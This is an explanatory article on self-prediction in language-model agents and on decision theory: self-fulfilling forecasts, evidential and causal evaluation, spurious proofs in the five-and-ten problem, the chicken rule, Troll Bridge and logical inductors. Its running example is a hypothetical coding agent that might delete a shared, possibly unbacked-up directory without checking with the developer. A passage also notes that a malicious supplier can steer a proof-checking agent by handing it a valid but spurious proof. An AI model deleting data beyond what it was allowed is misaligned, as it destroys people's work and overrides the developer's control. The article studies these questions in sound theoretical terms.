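# Self-prediction in language models and self-fulfilling forecasts of an agent's own actions

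## What it means for an agent to forecast its own action

Self-prediction is an agent's estimate of what it will do, or would do in a given situation. Decision theorists study such estimates because forecasting an action may change whether the agent takes it. This matters in practice now that companies give tools to language models, which are programs that produce text. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent built on a language model to free up space on a server. One command would do this quickly, but it would delete a shared directory that may not have a backup. Before the agent starts, the developer asks, "Will you run that command without checking with me?" The agent writes, "No, I would ask first." The question and answer stay in the text the agent works from, and when it reaches the shared directory, it stops and asks the developer.

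The forecast was right. But if the agent had answered "Yes, probably", it might have gone on to delete the directory, and that forecast would have been right too. The developer cannot tell from accuracy alone which action was better, or whether the answer helped cause the action.

### Forecasts and decisions

A forecast assigns a probability to an event, while a decision settles an event that is up to the agent. The same sentence can express either. *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* gives the example "I am going to fail this exam." A worried student who says this is making a prediction, while a student who means to fail on purpose is announcing a plan. We might distinguish the two by what supports them, since evidence supports the prediction and reasons for failing support the plan. Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, granted that the difference is intuitively clear but refused to base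 a philosophical account on that intuition.

Thompson (1998) recounts an illustration from Anscombe's *Intention* in which a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what is in his basket. If either list doesn't match the basket, the detective fixes the mistake by correcting his list, whereas the shopper fixes it by changing what is in the basket.

If a developer asks an agent whether it would delete a directory without permission, and it answers "No, I would ask first", the answer could be a forecast or a decision. If the agent later deletes the directory without asking, a developer who took the answer as a forecast will say it was inaccurate, while one who took it as a decision will say the agent broke its word. For a language model, it is unclear which reading is correct, or whether the distinction applies at all. Calling the answer a forecast leaves open whether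 it is also a decision. Researchers who study self-prediction elicit quite different kinds of forecast. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) asks a model for an early word of an answer it has not yet given, while *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asks in which of two situations the model would be more likely to take some action.

A forecast's effect on the act is separate from its accuracy. Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, frames this effect in terms of probability, which suits an agent that is seldom certain. A self-fulfilling forecast raises the probability of what it forecasts, as when an agent writes that it will ask and is then more likely to ask. A self-refuting forecast lowers that probability, as when the agent writes "I will probably forget to look for a backup" and writing this reminds it to look. An inert forecast leaves the probability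 unchanged. For example, if the agent answers the developer's question in one session and a fresh session does the work with no record of the answer, the answer can't affect what the agent does.

A self-fulfilling forecast makes the predicted act more likely, but it can still be false. If a forecast raises the chance of an act from 10% to 30%, it will still usually turn out wrong. A forecast that has no effect on the act can still be a good one. Mathematicians call a forecast a fixed point if it is accurate even after its own effect on the act is included, and an agent may have several.

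### How a written forecast becomes input

A language model works on tokens, integers that each stand for a word or a piece of one. Given the sequence so far, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one, adds it to the end, and runs the network again on the longer sequence. The probability of a whole text x₁, x₂, …, xₙ is therefore a product in which each factor depends on everything to its left:

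P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The agent's answer to the developer is a few tokens in this sequence. The model conditions on that answer for each later token it generates, including the tokens of a command.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, carries information from one model call to the next. At each call, the model either writes a message to the user or requests a tool, such as a shell command. The surrounding program runs the command, appends the result to the prompt and calls the model again. It also keeps the model's tool requests and reasoning in this record, so the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. The reasoning is encrypted, but the server can decrypt it. Codex sends the full record with every request instead of relying on the server to store the conversation. A forecast made ten commands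 ago can therefore reach the model only through this record. When the conversation nears the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens for one call, Codex replaces the record with a shorter one that may omit the forecast.

A sentence in the input does not necessarily influence what the model does. Most current models are transformers, networks with an attention mechanism. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that this mechanism helps the model focus on the most relevant parts of its input. A sentence about the directory may have a strong effect when the directory comes up and almost none while the agent is renaming files.

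In pre-training, developers feed the network an enormous body of data, and an algorithm adjusts its weights, the strengths of its internal connections, when it makes mistakes. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that because the model's own predictions never influenced this data, training gives it no incentive to allow for their effects. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model produces outputs and developers reward those that people prefer or that pass an automatic check, which makes similar outputs more likely. If a rewarded output contains a forecast, training can reinforce the forecast along with the rest. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) observes that current practice treats the pretrained predictor as only a starting point for a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action after each history.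 The probability of the tokens that spell a delete command was once an estimate of what some author would write next, but when the model is connected to a shell, it is the chance that the agent sends the command.

### Three routes from forecast to act

A forecast can affect an agent's action by changing how the agent values its options or by being part of the text in its context. In other cases, the action is read off from the forecast, so there is no separate choice for the forecast to influence.

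On the valuation route the agent compares options by their estimated worth, and the forecast enters the estimates. Say the agent expects that after deleting the directory it would inspect the result and restore anything missing. Deletion then looks cheap. An agent that expects to move straight on to the next task should rate the same command as dangerous. There is nothing wrong with this, since any sensible plan takes account of what the planner will do later. Meulemans and colleagues define an agent that plans in just this way. It has a self-model, which predicts its own actions, and an environment model, which predicts what it will observe, and after history h it picks the action a with the highest value of

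Q(h, a) = E[(1 − γ) · r + γ · V(h, a, e)]

Here e is the next observation, r is the reward that comes with it, and γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) sets the weight of future rewards. V is the value of everything that follows if the agent behaves as its self-model predicts.

An agent's forecast of its own action can distort how it values that action. For example, an agent may be sure that it will not run a command. It reasons that it would run the command only if its instructions were corrupt, so it expects that running it would be disastrous. It therefore gives the command a low value and does not run it, which makes the forecast true. The same reasoning can also raise a value. If the agent assumes that it would run the command only after finding a backup, it judges the command safe and runs it without having looked for one. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) call the harmful low estimate a spurious counterfactual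 in *Embedded Agency*. It is a false valuation of an untaken action that persists only because it keeps the agent from taking that action. Their standard example is the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent that reasons about its own choice takes five dollars when it could have taken ten.

The context route does not require the agent to value anything. The network continues a transcript that contains the sentence "No, I would ask first", and a continuation in which the assistant asks fits that transcript better than one in which it deletes. If someone had changed the "No" to "Yes" before work began, the same mechanism would have made deletion more likely, even though the agent never wrote the altered sentence. This would happen whether or not the sentence reported a real estimate. The sentence stops having this effect once it drops out of the context.

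A simple program can take an agent's action directly from its forecast. The program asks the model for the probability that it will run the command, and runs the command if the number exceeds one half. The forecast is then also the decision. The tradeoff between losing the directory and gaining free space affects that decision only to the extent that training has already shaped the number. A theoretical agent named Self-AIXI comes close to this. It derives from AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, but is uncertain of its own strategy. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes Self-AIXI as replacing planning altogether with an interaction between a self-model and an environment model, and suggests that human planning is arguably similar, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will end up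 following. However, Self-AIXI still chooses its present move by comparing values, and relies on the self-model only for its later moves.

In each case, the developer sees the same transcript, a "No" followed by a request for permission. Editing the written answer would directly interfere with the context route, but would affect a valuation only if the new words changed the agent's estimates. The routes can also combine when a sentence in the context changes the values that the agent then compares.

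### The act as evidence and the act as cause

The valuation route depends on what an agent means by "if I did this", and here decision theory offers two answers. Both need the idea of conditional probability, the probability of B among the cases in which A holds:

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

An example with invented figures shows where they differ. Half of all servers have careless administrators, the other half have careful ones, and the agent cannot tell which kind it has. Careless administrators write loose instructions, which make the agent more likely to run the command, and they also neglect backups. Out of 100 sessions, the agent runs the command in 40 of the 50 with careless administrators and in 10 of the 50 with careful ones. Running it destroys data half the time on a careless administrator's server and one time in ten on a careful one's. The agent therefore runs the command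 50 times and destroys data 21 times (20 plus 1), so P(loss | run) is 0.42.

Evidential evaluation uses that figure because learning that it has run the command should make the agent suspect that the server's administrator is careless. Causal evaluation counts only what the act brings about. Running the command does not make an administrator careless, so the agent keeps the original even odds, and the chance of loss is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30. If the benefit of the free space is 0.35 times the harm of a loss, the agent should leave the directory alone under evidential evaluation and delete it under causal evaluation.

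Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, write the difference as a single term. For an action a, an outcome e and a hidden state s (here, the kind of administrator):

- Evidential: P(e | a) = Σₛ P(e | s, a) · P(s | a)
- Causal: P(e | do(a)) = Σₛ P(e | s, a) · P(s)

The notation do(a) means that the agent imagines setting the action from outside and ignores whatever would normally have led to it. Defenders of causal evaluation argue that an act under one's own control should not change one's beliefs about things it cannot affect. Defenders of evidential evaluation reply that if an act is more likely in some hidden states than in others, it carries information about those states, regardless of how they are causally related to the act.

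Neither evidential nor causal evaluation gives the better result in every example. Everitt and colleagues imagine a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats and also makes them ill. Stroking a kitten is then evidence of infection, so an agent using evidential evaluation avoids it, even though stroking doesn't cause infection. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take a closed box alone or take it together with a second box containing a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it expected the agent to leave the second box. An agent using evidential evaluation takes only the closed box and almost always gets the million. An agent using causal evaluation takes both, because the contents are already fixed, and usually gets only the thousand. In a 2009 survey that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4% of philosophers favoured taking both boxes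 and 21.3% favoured taking one. The set-up requires only that the act be correlated with something it does not cause, so it is less contrived than it sounds. They also note that a predictor with access to an AI's source code could be very accurate.

A system trained to predict tends by construction toward evidential evaluation. Meulemans and colleagues base their theory on evidential evaluation partly because present-day foundation models estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily allow for causal intervention. Such a predictor's estimate of how things went after an agent ran the command will mix the command's effects with information about the kind of server it tends to be run on. This does not mean that an agent built on the predictor and then changed by reinforcement learning also chooses in this way.

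### Conditioning on an act of probability zero

Evidential evaluation fails when the agent knows what it will do. If the agent is certain that it will not run the command, then P(run) and P(run and loss) are both 0, so P(loss | run) is 0/0, which is undefined. The agent cannot compare the two options because it has no estimate for one of them. Pruss (2026), in *Good's Theorem, perfect rationality, and conditioning on zero probability events*, finds the same problem for perfectly rational agents. Such an agent has no chance of taking the worse option, so the expected utility conditional on taking it is undefined, even though that value is needed to show that the option is worse. Pruss offers the reply that real agents always have some chance of slipping, which would make the expected utility defined, but he says he is not entirely satisfied with it.

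The formal theories mostly rule this case out by assumption. Everitt and colleagues require the agent's model to give every action some probability, even though they also assume the agent's actual policy is deterministic, so the model is slightly wrong about the agent by design. Meulemans and colleagues call their version of this condition a grain of uncertainty, and note that it holds if the agent gives some credence to a universe in which everything, including its own actions, happens at random. Causal evaluation instead uses P(s) where evidential evaluation uses P(s | a), and according to the forum post *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*, it never generates undefined estimates. It still needs P(e | s, a), the chance of loss on each kind of server if the command runs. An agent that never runs the command has no cases of its own to estimate this from, so it has to use a causal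 model.

A standard language model gives every token a probability above zero, so an exact 0/0 does not arise, but a probability near zero can do almost as much harm. Suppose the model puts the chance of running the command at one in a million. If it puts the chance of running it and losing data at one in ten million, the conditional probability of loss is 0.1, but if it puts that chance at nine in ten million, the conditional probability is 0.9. An error of less than one in a million can therefore move the estimated risk from 0.1 to 0.9. An agent that believes the higher figure will not run the command, so it will not find out whether the figure is right.

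## How a proof about one's own choice can make itself true

Some decision theorists study agents that choose by proof instead of by probability. Such an agent knows its own source code and tries to prove what each option would yield before it picks one. It can prove a sentence that leads it to take the worse option, even though every step of the proof follows from its axioms.

### The five-and-ten problem

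An agent that cares only about money can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. Demski and Garrabrant write this as two short programs. The universe program U runs the agent program A and pays whatever A returns, so U = 5 if A = 5 and U = 10 if A = 10. The agent has the source code of both programs. It reasons in a formal system, a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference, usually Peano arithmetic (PA). PA is a theory of the whole numbers, but it can express claims about programs and proofs by coding them as numbers.

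The agent spends a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form "if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof of such a sentence with x greater than y, it returns 5. Otherwise it returns 10. One would expect the search to fail, because ten dollars is more than five, and the agent to take the ten. Now consider the sentence S:

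S: if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0.

1. Suppose that S has a proof and the agent's search is long enough to reach it.
2. The agent then has a proof with x = 5 and y = 0, so it returns 5.
3. The universe pays 5, which makes the first half of S true.
4. Since the agent returns 5, "A = 10" is false. In formal logic "if P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, so the second half of S is true as well.
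5. Therefore, if S is provable, S is true.

This reasoning uses only the two source codes, so PA can carry it out, and PA therefore proves "if S is provable, then S". That may sound trivial, since we trust PA to prove only truths. But PA cannot prove the same thing about every sentence. Löb's theorem states that if PA proves "if P is provable, then P", it also proves P. With □ for "is provable", this is

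□(□P → P) → □P

Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, illustrates Löb's theorem with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture about prime numbers. If PA could prove "if the Riemann hypothesis is provable, then it is true", it would also prove the hypothesis, even if the hypothesis were false. A sound system, which proves only truths, therefore cannot prove most statements of this kind. S is an exception because the agent's code makes S true whenever the agent finds a proof of it.

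The proof of Löb's theorem uses a self-referential sentence L, which PA proves is equivalent to "if L is provable, then S". Suppose L is provable. Then PA proves "if L is provable, then S". PA also proves that L is provable, because the proof of L can be checked in PA, so PA proves S. Because of how the agent works, S is true if it is provable. So if L is provable, then S. This is what L states, and the whole argument can be carried out in PA, so PA proves L, and S follows.

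The agent therefore finds a proof of S and takes the five dollars. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent fails exactly when its search is long enough to find the proof, so more thinking time does not help. Everything the agent has proved is true. U pays 10 for returning 10, so S can hold only if the agent does not return 10, and an agent that has proved S can then prove that it will take the five dollars. Its forecast of its own action is correct, but it gets five dollars less than it could have.

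### Proof order and proof length

Several readers commenting on *Decision Theory* (2018), the forum version of Demski and Garrabrant's discussion, asked why the same argument can't prove the mirror image of S, on which the ten yields 10 and the five yields 0. The agent's code returns 5 if it finds a proof, but returns 10 only if the search for one fails. PA cannot prove that the search will fail without the added assumption that PA is consistent, which, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, it cannot prove.

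A programmer could remove this bias by having the agent accept the first proof that ranks the two bills, whichever way it ranks them. The outcome then depends on the search order. If the agent tries short proofs first, it takes the ten, because it can read the true payoffs from U's code. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that spurious proofs can also be short, and that they barely lengthen as the universe becomes harder to predict. If someone rewrites U as a convoluted program that provably does the same thing, the shortest proof is a spurious one that bypasses the complications. In the forum discussion, Demski adds that people who build theorem provers don't usually ask whether the search order affects which theorems are true, so a programmer could introduce the bias without noticing.

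In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) identifies what an agent of this kind must know about itself for the argument to work. (UDT is updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to follow the policy it would have chosen in advance.) The agent twice infers "I will find that proof" from "a proof exists". To do so, it must know, for example, that it would find a proof that taking the ten yields 0 before any proof that taking the ten yields something else. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes an agent that receives its proof from outside and checks only whether it is valid. A malicious supplier can control this agent's action by giving it a valid but spurious proof.

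Löb's theorem puts no limit on the length of proofs, but a real agent has limited memory. Critch proves a version for such agents that measures a proof's length in characters. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough. Suppose the system proves that, for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. Then there is some threshold such that the system proves that p(k) is true for every k above it.

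For the five-and-ten agent, let p(k) be the sentence S about an agent that searches all proofs of up to k characters. The agent's code satisfies the theorem's premise, so by the theorem, S is true for every k above some threshold, and the agent takes the five. An agent with a very small k finds no proof and takes the ten by default, so a larger search limit leads to a worse choice here. The theorem does not give the size of that threshold.

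In Critch's own example, a proof makes itself true as it does in the five-and-ten problem, but the result is good for both players. The example uses the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate (2 units each) than if both defect (1 each). Critch's program FairBot reads its opponent's code and cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k characters that the opponent will cooperate with it. When two FairBots meet, each one's cooperation seems to depend on the other cooperating first, and Critch reports that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he asked at first got the outcome wrong. For large k, both programs find the proof and cooperate.

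### The chicken rule

In 2011 Vladimir Slepnev published a repair in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, crediting the basic idea to Vladimir Nesov and himself. The agent has an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly reports whether any sentence has a proof. The agent first checks whether the system proves that the agent will not take some action. If so, it takes that action at once, which is called the chicken rule, or "playing chicken with the universe". Otherwise, it looks for a provable payoff for each action and takes the action with the highest payoff it finds.

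Suppose the system proved that taking the ten yields 0. It also proves, from U's code, that taking the ten yields 10. Both results can hold only if the agent does not take the ten, so the system would prove that it doesn't. But then the chicken rule would make the agent take the ten, and the system would have proved something false. A sound system therefore never proves that the ten yields 0. It proves only the correct payoff for each action, so the agent takes the ten.

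The rule works by preventing the agent from knowing in advance what it will do. Benson-Tilsen finds this unsatisfying because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. He also notes that an agent able to rewrite its own code might delete the rule. The rule also carries over poorly to probabilities. The obvious analogue is to take any action that has probability zero, but in one framework for assigning probabilities to logical sentences, this may raise the action's probability only to an infinitesimal amount.

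Researchers later found that an agent with an oracle does not need a separate chicken rule. It can go through the possible payoffs from best to worst and take the first action that provably yields the payoff it is checking. In the forum discussion, Demski recommends looking for the proof with the highest payoff instead of accepting any proof. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent checks for a payoff of 10 first, finds a proof that taking the ten-dollar bill yields it, and takes the bill. It never searches for proofs of a payoff of 0, so a spurious proof that the ten yields 0 can't affect its choice.

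The oracle alone would not be enough. Suppose an agent consults one and compares the first provable payoff it finds for each bill, checking 0 first for the ten-dollar bill and 5 first for the five-dollar bill. If PA proved that the agent does not take the ten, the agent would record 0 for the ten and 5 for the five, so it would not take the ten. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore does prove that the agent does not take the ten, and the agent takes the five. Benson-Tilsen shows that simple agents like this one are guaranteed the best result in every such problem only if they start the search for every action with a payoff at least as high as any that is possible. If the system then proved that the agent would not take an action, that action would look as good as any action could. This search order has the same effect as the chicken rule without needing an explicit instruction.

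### Troll Bridge

*Troll Bridge*, a forum post that credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, describes a problem that defeats agents with these protections. An agent wants to cross a bridge guarded by a troll, who blows up the bridge if the agent crosses for "a dumb reason", such as unsound logic. Crossing safely is worth 10, being on the bridge when it explodes is worth −10, and wading through the stream instead is worth 0. In the purely logical version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. The agent takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove, and by default it does not cross. It reasons as follows:

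1. Suppose I cross, and suppose there is a proof that crossing yields −10.
2. My code lets me cross only if I have proved that crossing yields 10 or 0.
3. PA then proves two different payoffs for crossing, so it proves that I don't cross. But I do cross, and PA can verify this by tracing my program, so PA is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing yields −10.

So if it is provable that crossing yields −10, then crossing does yield −10. By Löb's theorem, it is therefore provable that crossing yields −10. The agent can also prove that staying off the bridge yields 0, so it stays off. If PA is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, the troll would have left the bridge alone had the agent crossed.

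Refusing to cross is defensible, because PA cannot prove its own consistency, so an agent that acts only on proofs can't establish that the bridge is safe. *Troll Bridge* objects to the reasoning behind the refusal. The agent should be unsure what would happen if it crossed, but it is certain the bridge would explode, as though crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. One reader thought the reasoning was sane, because an agent that crosses must have proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. The reply compares the agent to a chess player, who must work out where a move leads before calling it insane. Otherwise the player might avoid a move because it looks insane, when it looks insane only because the player avoids it.

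In the probabilistic version, the agent can weigh risks. It assigns probability 1 to whatever it can prove and 0 to whatever it can refute. It also follows a chicken rule, which makes it cross if it assigns probability 0 to crossing and stay off if it assigns probability 0 to staying off. This keeps its conditional probabilities defined. Otherwise, it evaluates its actions evidentially and stays off if they tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because it assigned probability 0 to crossing.

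Suppose again that the agent crosses and that there is a proof that crossing yields −10. The expected payoff of crossing is then −10, which is worse than 0, so the agent didn't cross for the better payoff. It must have crossed because of the probability-zero clause, so the troll blows up the bridge and crossing does yield −10. Löb's theorem again turns this argument into a proof that crossing yields −10, so the agent doesn't cross.

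The argument doesn't depend on the size of the loss. Suppose the loss from an explosion is only 0.000001. Crossing is then worth the risk unless the chance of an explosion exceeds about 99.99999%. An evidential agent may be almost certain that its logic is consistent, but it still refuses to cross, because it has a proof that crossing leads to an explosion and so treats the explosion as certain. For this reason, *Troll Bridge* treats the probabilistic version as more damaging. In the logical version, the agent reasons strangely but may be right to stay off the bridge, whereas in the probabilistic version it seems to make the wrong choice.

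The agent on the bridge reasons like the one that refuses to stroke a kitten because stroking is evidence of a parasite. Each agent adds the action to what it knows and works out what follows. The agent on the bridge concludes that if it crosses, something has gone wrong with its own reasoning. Changing how the agent breaks ties does not help, since the troll can change its trigger to match. The problem also arises for an agent that doesn't know every logical truth, as long as it eventually finds this proof. *Troll Bridge* reports, without giving the derivation, that a learning agent could cross safely many times and then stop for good once it found the proof.

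Removing the chicken rule would remove the troll's trigger but also bring back the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem, which *Troll Bridge* describes as much more common. Another idea was to use proof length to decide which conditionals describe real consequences. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* argues against this with a similar choice without a troll. One action yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 otherwise, while the other always yields 5.

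### Whether the logical "if" is to blame

One objection is that all this comes from using the wrong "if". In formal logic, every conditional about an action the agent doesn't take is true, but people don't mean that "if" when they ask what would happen if they took the ten. Benson-Tilsen agrees that the two meanings can differ, and that a conditional that is true only because the agent won't take the action is irrelevant to the decision. He also describes a simple fix. The agent can get the right payoffs by considering what U would pay any program that returned 10, instead of what follows from the claim that its own program returns 10.

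This fix requires the agent to separate its own program from the rest of the universe, which is easy here because U runs the agent only once. In Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem, the universe runs the agent's program twice, once to decide whether to put a million dollars in the closed box and once to find out which boxes the agent takes. An agent that imagines replacing only the later run will take both boxes and get only a thousand dollars. To get the million, it must recognise that the earlier run is also its own. Benson-Tilsen studies agents that reason from their own output because he wants to understand agents that can find copies of themselves by deduction. The objection therefore explains what goes wrong in the five-and-ten problem, but it does not offer a substitute for the logical "if" that works in every problem that involves copies or accurate predictors.

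In the forum discussion, Demski answers the objection that the five-and-ten agent is just badly written by saying that somebody once seriously proposed something like it, and that it looks reasonable to anyone who hasn't met spurious proofs. People seem to avoid the trap without effort. Someone who is sure to take the ten may think "I'd have to be blind!" when asked to imagine taking the five, but this absurd thought does no harm because it counts against the worse option. Demski and Garrabrant think the problem shows that nobody has a satisfactory account of what an agent does when it considers an action it will not take. They do not predict that future machines will pick up the wrong bill.

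### Counterfactual values that need not follow proofs

Demski proposed such an account in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021). He distinguishes the payoff the agent expects on learning that it has crossed from the payoff it assigns to crossing when it decides. Evidential evaluation treats these as the same. Demski treats the second as a subjective judgement, much as many statisticians treat probabilities. Subjective probabilities can start at almost any values that obey a few coherence rules, and Demski looks for similar rules for counterfactuals. He writes C(X | B) for "if B happened, X would happen", and his basic rule is that if C(X | B) holds and B happens, then X happens. The agent can test the judgement by doing B, but the rule does not require the judgement to agree with everything the agent has proved about B.

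This blocks the argument about the bridge. Even if there is a proof that crossing yields −10, the agent may still assign 10 to crossing. It may then cross because crossing looks better, and the troll has no reason to blow up the bridge. The bad result being provable therefore no longer implies that it is true, so Löb's theorem does not apply and the proof never appears. Without that proof, the agent's conditional expectation can also be 10, so the two values differ only under the false supposition that the proof exists.

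Demski thinks an agent's counterfactual expectations should agree with its conditional ones in practice. He argues that if they differ, someone can offer the agent a Dutch book, a set of bets that it accepts one by one and that together guarantee a loss. He therefore rejects a more permissive theory that would allow them to differ.

If the troll instead blew up the bridge whenever the two quantities differed, Demski argues, it would punish every agent that departs from evidential evaluation. Since evidential agents don't cross anyway, he says, nobody should cross and there would be no dilemma. It is harder to explain, under his proposal, why the two quantities would agree when no rule of logic requires it. Demski wants further constraints that would bring them together over time, at least where the agent gets good feedback about the results of its actions. He had not worked out these constraints,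 and said this made him less confident in the view.

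## Why an untried action can keep a false low estimate

The agent takes the five-dollar bill because it has proved a sentence about itself. An agent that only estimates what its actions are worth can get stuck in the same way. It gives an action a low estimate, so it doesn't take the action and never collects the evidence that would raise the estimate.

### A bet that never comes due

Decision theorists studying this failure needed a model of an agent that has its own source code but is still unsure what it will do. Ordinary probability theory can't describe such an agent, because it assumes that anyone who knows a program also knows its output. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) proposes a partial solution called a logical inductor. A logical inductor assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language, including sentences about what a program will output,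 and improves these probabilities while a slower process proves theorems.

A logical inductor works like a stock market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. The share's price on day n is the sentence's probability, Pₙ. The traders are betting strategies that run in polynomial time. The market is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. Suppose the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" stayed at 30 cents as n grew. Only about one digit in ten is a 7, so a trader could keep making money by selling these shares every day. The price must therefore settle near 10 cents.

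Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as interesting in theory but impractical. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, and it does not make decisions, so anyone who wants an agent has to add a rule for choosing actions.

Suppose the agent chooses between the two bills every day. It looks up its expected payoff conditional on taking each bill, then takes the one with the higher expected payoff. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant shows that this agent can take the five forever. He imagines a market in which one trader starts with most of the money and spends it on conditional contracts, which are bets that count only if some condition holds. The trader bets that the agent will get 5 if it takes the five and nothing if it takes the ten.

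A trader can build a conditional contract from ordinary shares. Let q be the market's current probability that the agent gets paid if it takes the ten. To bet against payment, the trader buys q shares in "the agent takes the ten" and sells one share in "the agent takes the ten and gets paid". By the definition of conditional probability, the purchase costs exactly what the sale brings in. The result depends on what the agent does:

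- If the agent takes the five, both kinds of share are worthless and the trader gains and loses nothing.
- If the agent takes the ten and gets nothing, the trader gains q.
- If the agent takes the ten and gets paid, the trader loses 1 − q.

The trader's bets push the estimated value of the ten down to zero. The agent then takes the five, so the contract about the ten is void. The contract about the five is accurate, because the five yields 5. The trader has lost nothing and can place the same bets the next day. Other traders might know that the ten pays 10, but their contracts about it are void too, so they never earn enough to move the price. This market satisfies the definition of a logical inductor even though one of its prices is badly wrong every day.

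According to a reply under the post, an inductor would avoid this particular problem and take the ten if it gave probability 1 to whatever it had already proved and kept its prices consistent with elementary logic, because the payoffs follow from the code. But the example stands in for harder problems, where the agent has no proof of the payoffs and must generalise from experience. The rich trader is also a worst case. Theorists look for the most hostile trader that the definition allows because it is hard to work out in detail how such a market would develop. The construction shows that the definition does not guarantee good choices, but not how often a market would lead to bad ones.

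One reader suggested adding traders who would keep the market's probability of each action above some minimum. These traders would not help, because the bad trader's contracts stay void until the agent takes the ten.

### Exploration

Exploration means taking an action now and then, whatever its estimated value, to learn what it leads to. Garrabrant illustrates the need for it with a game in which going left always wins and going right wins half the time. A plain maximiser goes left if P(win | left) is greater than P(win | right), and otherwise goes right. The inductor might put the chance of winning at about one half for right and about zero for left. The agent then goes right every time and wins half its games, which matches the estimate for right. Because the agent never goes left, the inductor gets no feedback on the estimate for left, and the agent can keep going right for ever.

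Garrabrant's repair uses the agent's forecast of its own action. With a small number ε as the exploration rate, the agent follows these rules:

1. If Pₙ(left) is below ε, go left.
2. If Pₙ(right) is below ε, go right.
3. Otherwise, go whichever way has the higher estimated chance of winning.

Suppose the agent starts out going right. If the price of "the agent goes left" fell below ε and stayed there, the agent would keep going left, and traders could buy those shares for almost nothing and collect a dollar each time. If the price stayed well above ε while the agent kept going right, traders could profit by selling. The price therefore stays near ε, and the agent goes left on roughly that fraction of days, which no fast trader can predict. Bets about going left are settled on those days. Left wins, so the traders who bet against it lose money and the estimate for left rises towards 1. The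 agent ends up going left with probability 1 − ε. If ε is 0.01, it wins 99.5% of its games.

Garrabrant also describes an agent that calculates how likely it is to have taken each action, given that it won, and then chooses actions with those probabilities, without ever comparing its options. If it goes left with probability q, it wins with probability q + (1 − q)/2, so the probability that it went left, given a win, is q / (q + (1 − q)/2). This equals q only when q is 0 or 1. The exploration rules exclude 0, so this agent ends up going left, like the maximiser.

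ε can't shrink at any rate that a fast program can compute, although it would be better if it shrank as the agent learns, since each detour to the right loses half a game on average. Suppose ε is 1/n on day n. On days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, a trader can buy just enough shares in "the agent goes left" to hold the price slightly above 1/n, so the exploration rule doesn't trigger. The shares turn out worthless, but they cost roughly 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, or about 1 in total. The trader can afford this forever, and so can another trader who keeps the estimate for right just above the estimate for left. The rich trader's bets against left are void on all of those days, so the agent never goes left on any of them.

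If ε stays at 0.01, the trader loses about a cent each time it repeats the trick and eventually runs out of money. If ε shrinks more slowly than 1/n, the trader can keep the trick going by picking days further apart. To prevent this, the agent has to explore infinitely often on every set of days that a fast program can pick out. Garrabrant says an agent can do this while the overall share of days on which it explores falls to zero.

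### What exploration costs

Some actions do lasting harm the first time an agent takes them. An agent that tries a ruinous action with probability 0.001 at each decision has a 63% chance of trying it at least once in a thousand decisions. The coding agent should not occasionally delete the shared directory to find out whether there was a backup. People seldom need such trials because they can extrapolate from what they know about how the world works. A logical inductor makes far weaker assumptions about its world, so it has less to extrapolate from.

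The purpose of exploration also depends on how often the agent will face the same choice. If it will face the choice many times, a bad result today provides information it can use later. If it will face the choice only once, exploration serves only to keep the probability of each action above zero, so that the agent's conditional estimates are defined.

There is also a subtler cost. Because the agent's exploration is unpredictable, it learns what happens when it takes an action unexpectedly, which may differ from what happens when others can see the action coming. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows this with a variant of the two bills, in which the agent also gets a much larger reward for being predictable in taking the five. The predictor is the agent's own market, so it knows exactly as much as the agent does. With invented figures, let the payoff be

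U = (value of the bill taken) + 100 · Pₙ(the agent takes the five)

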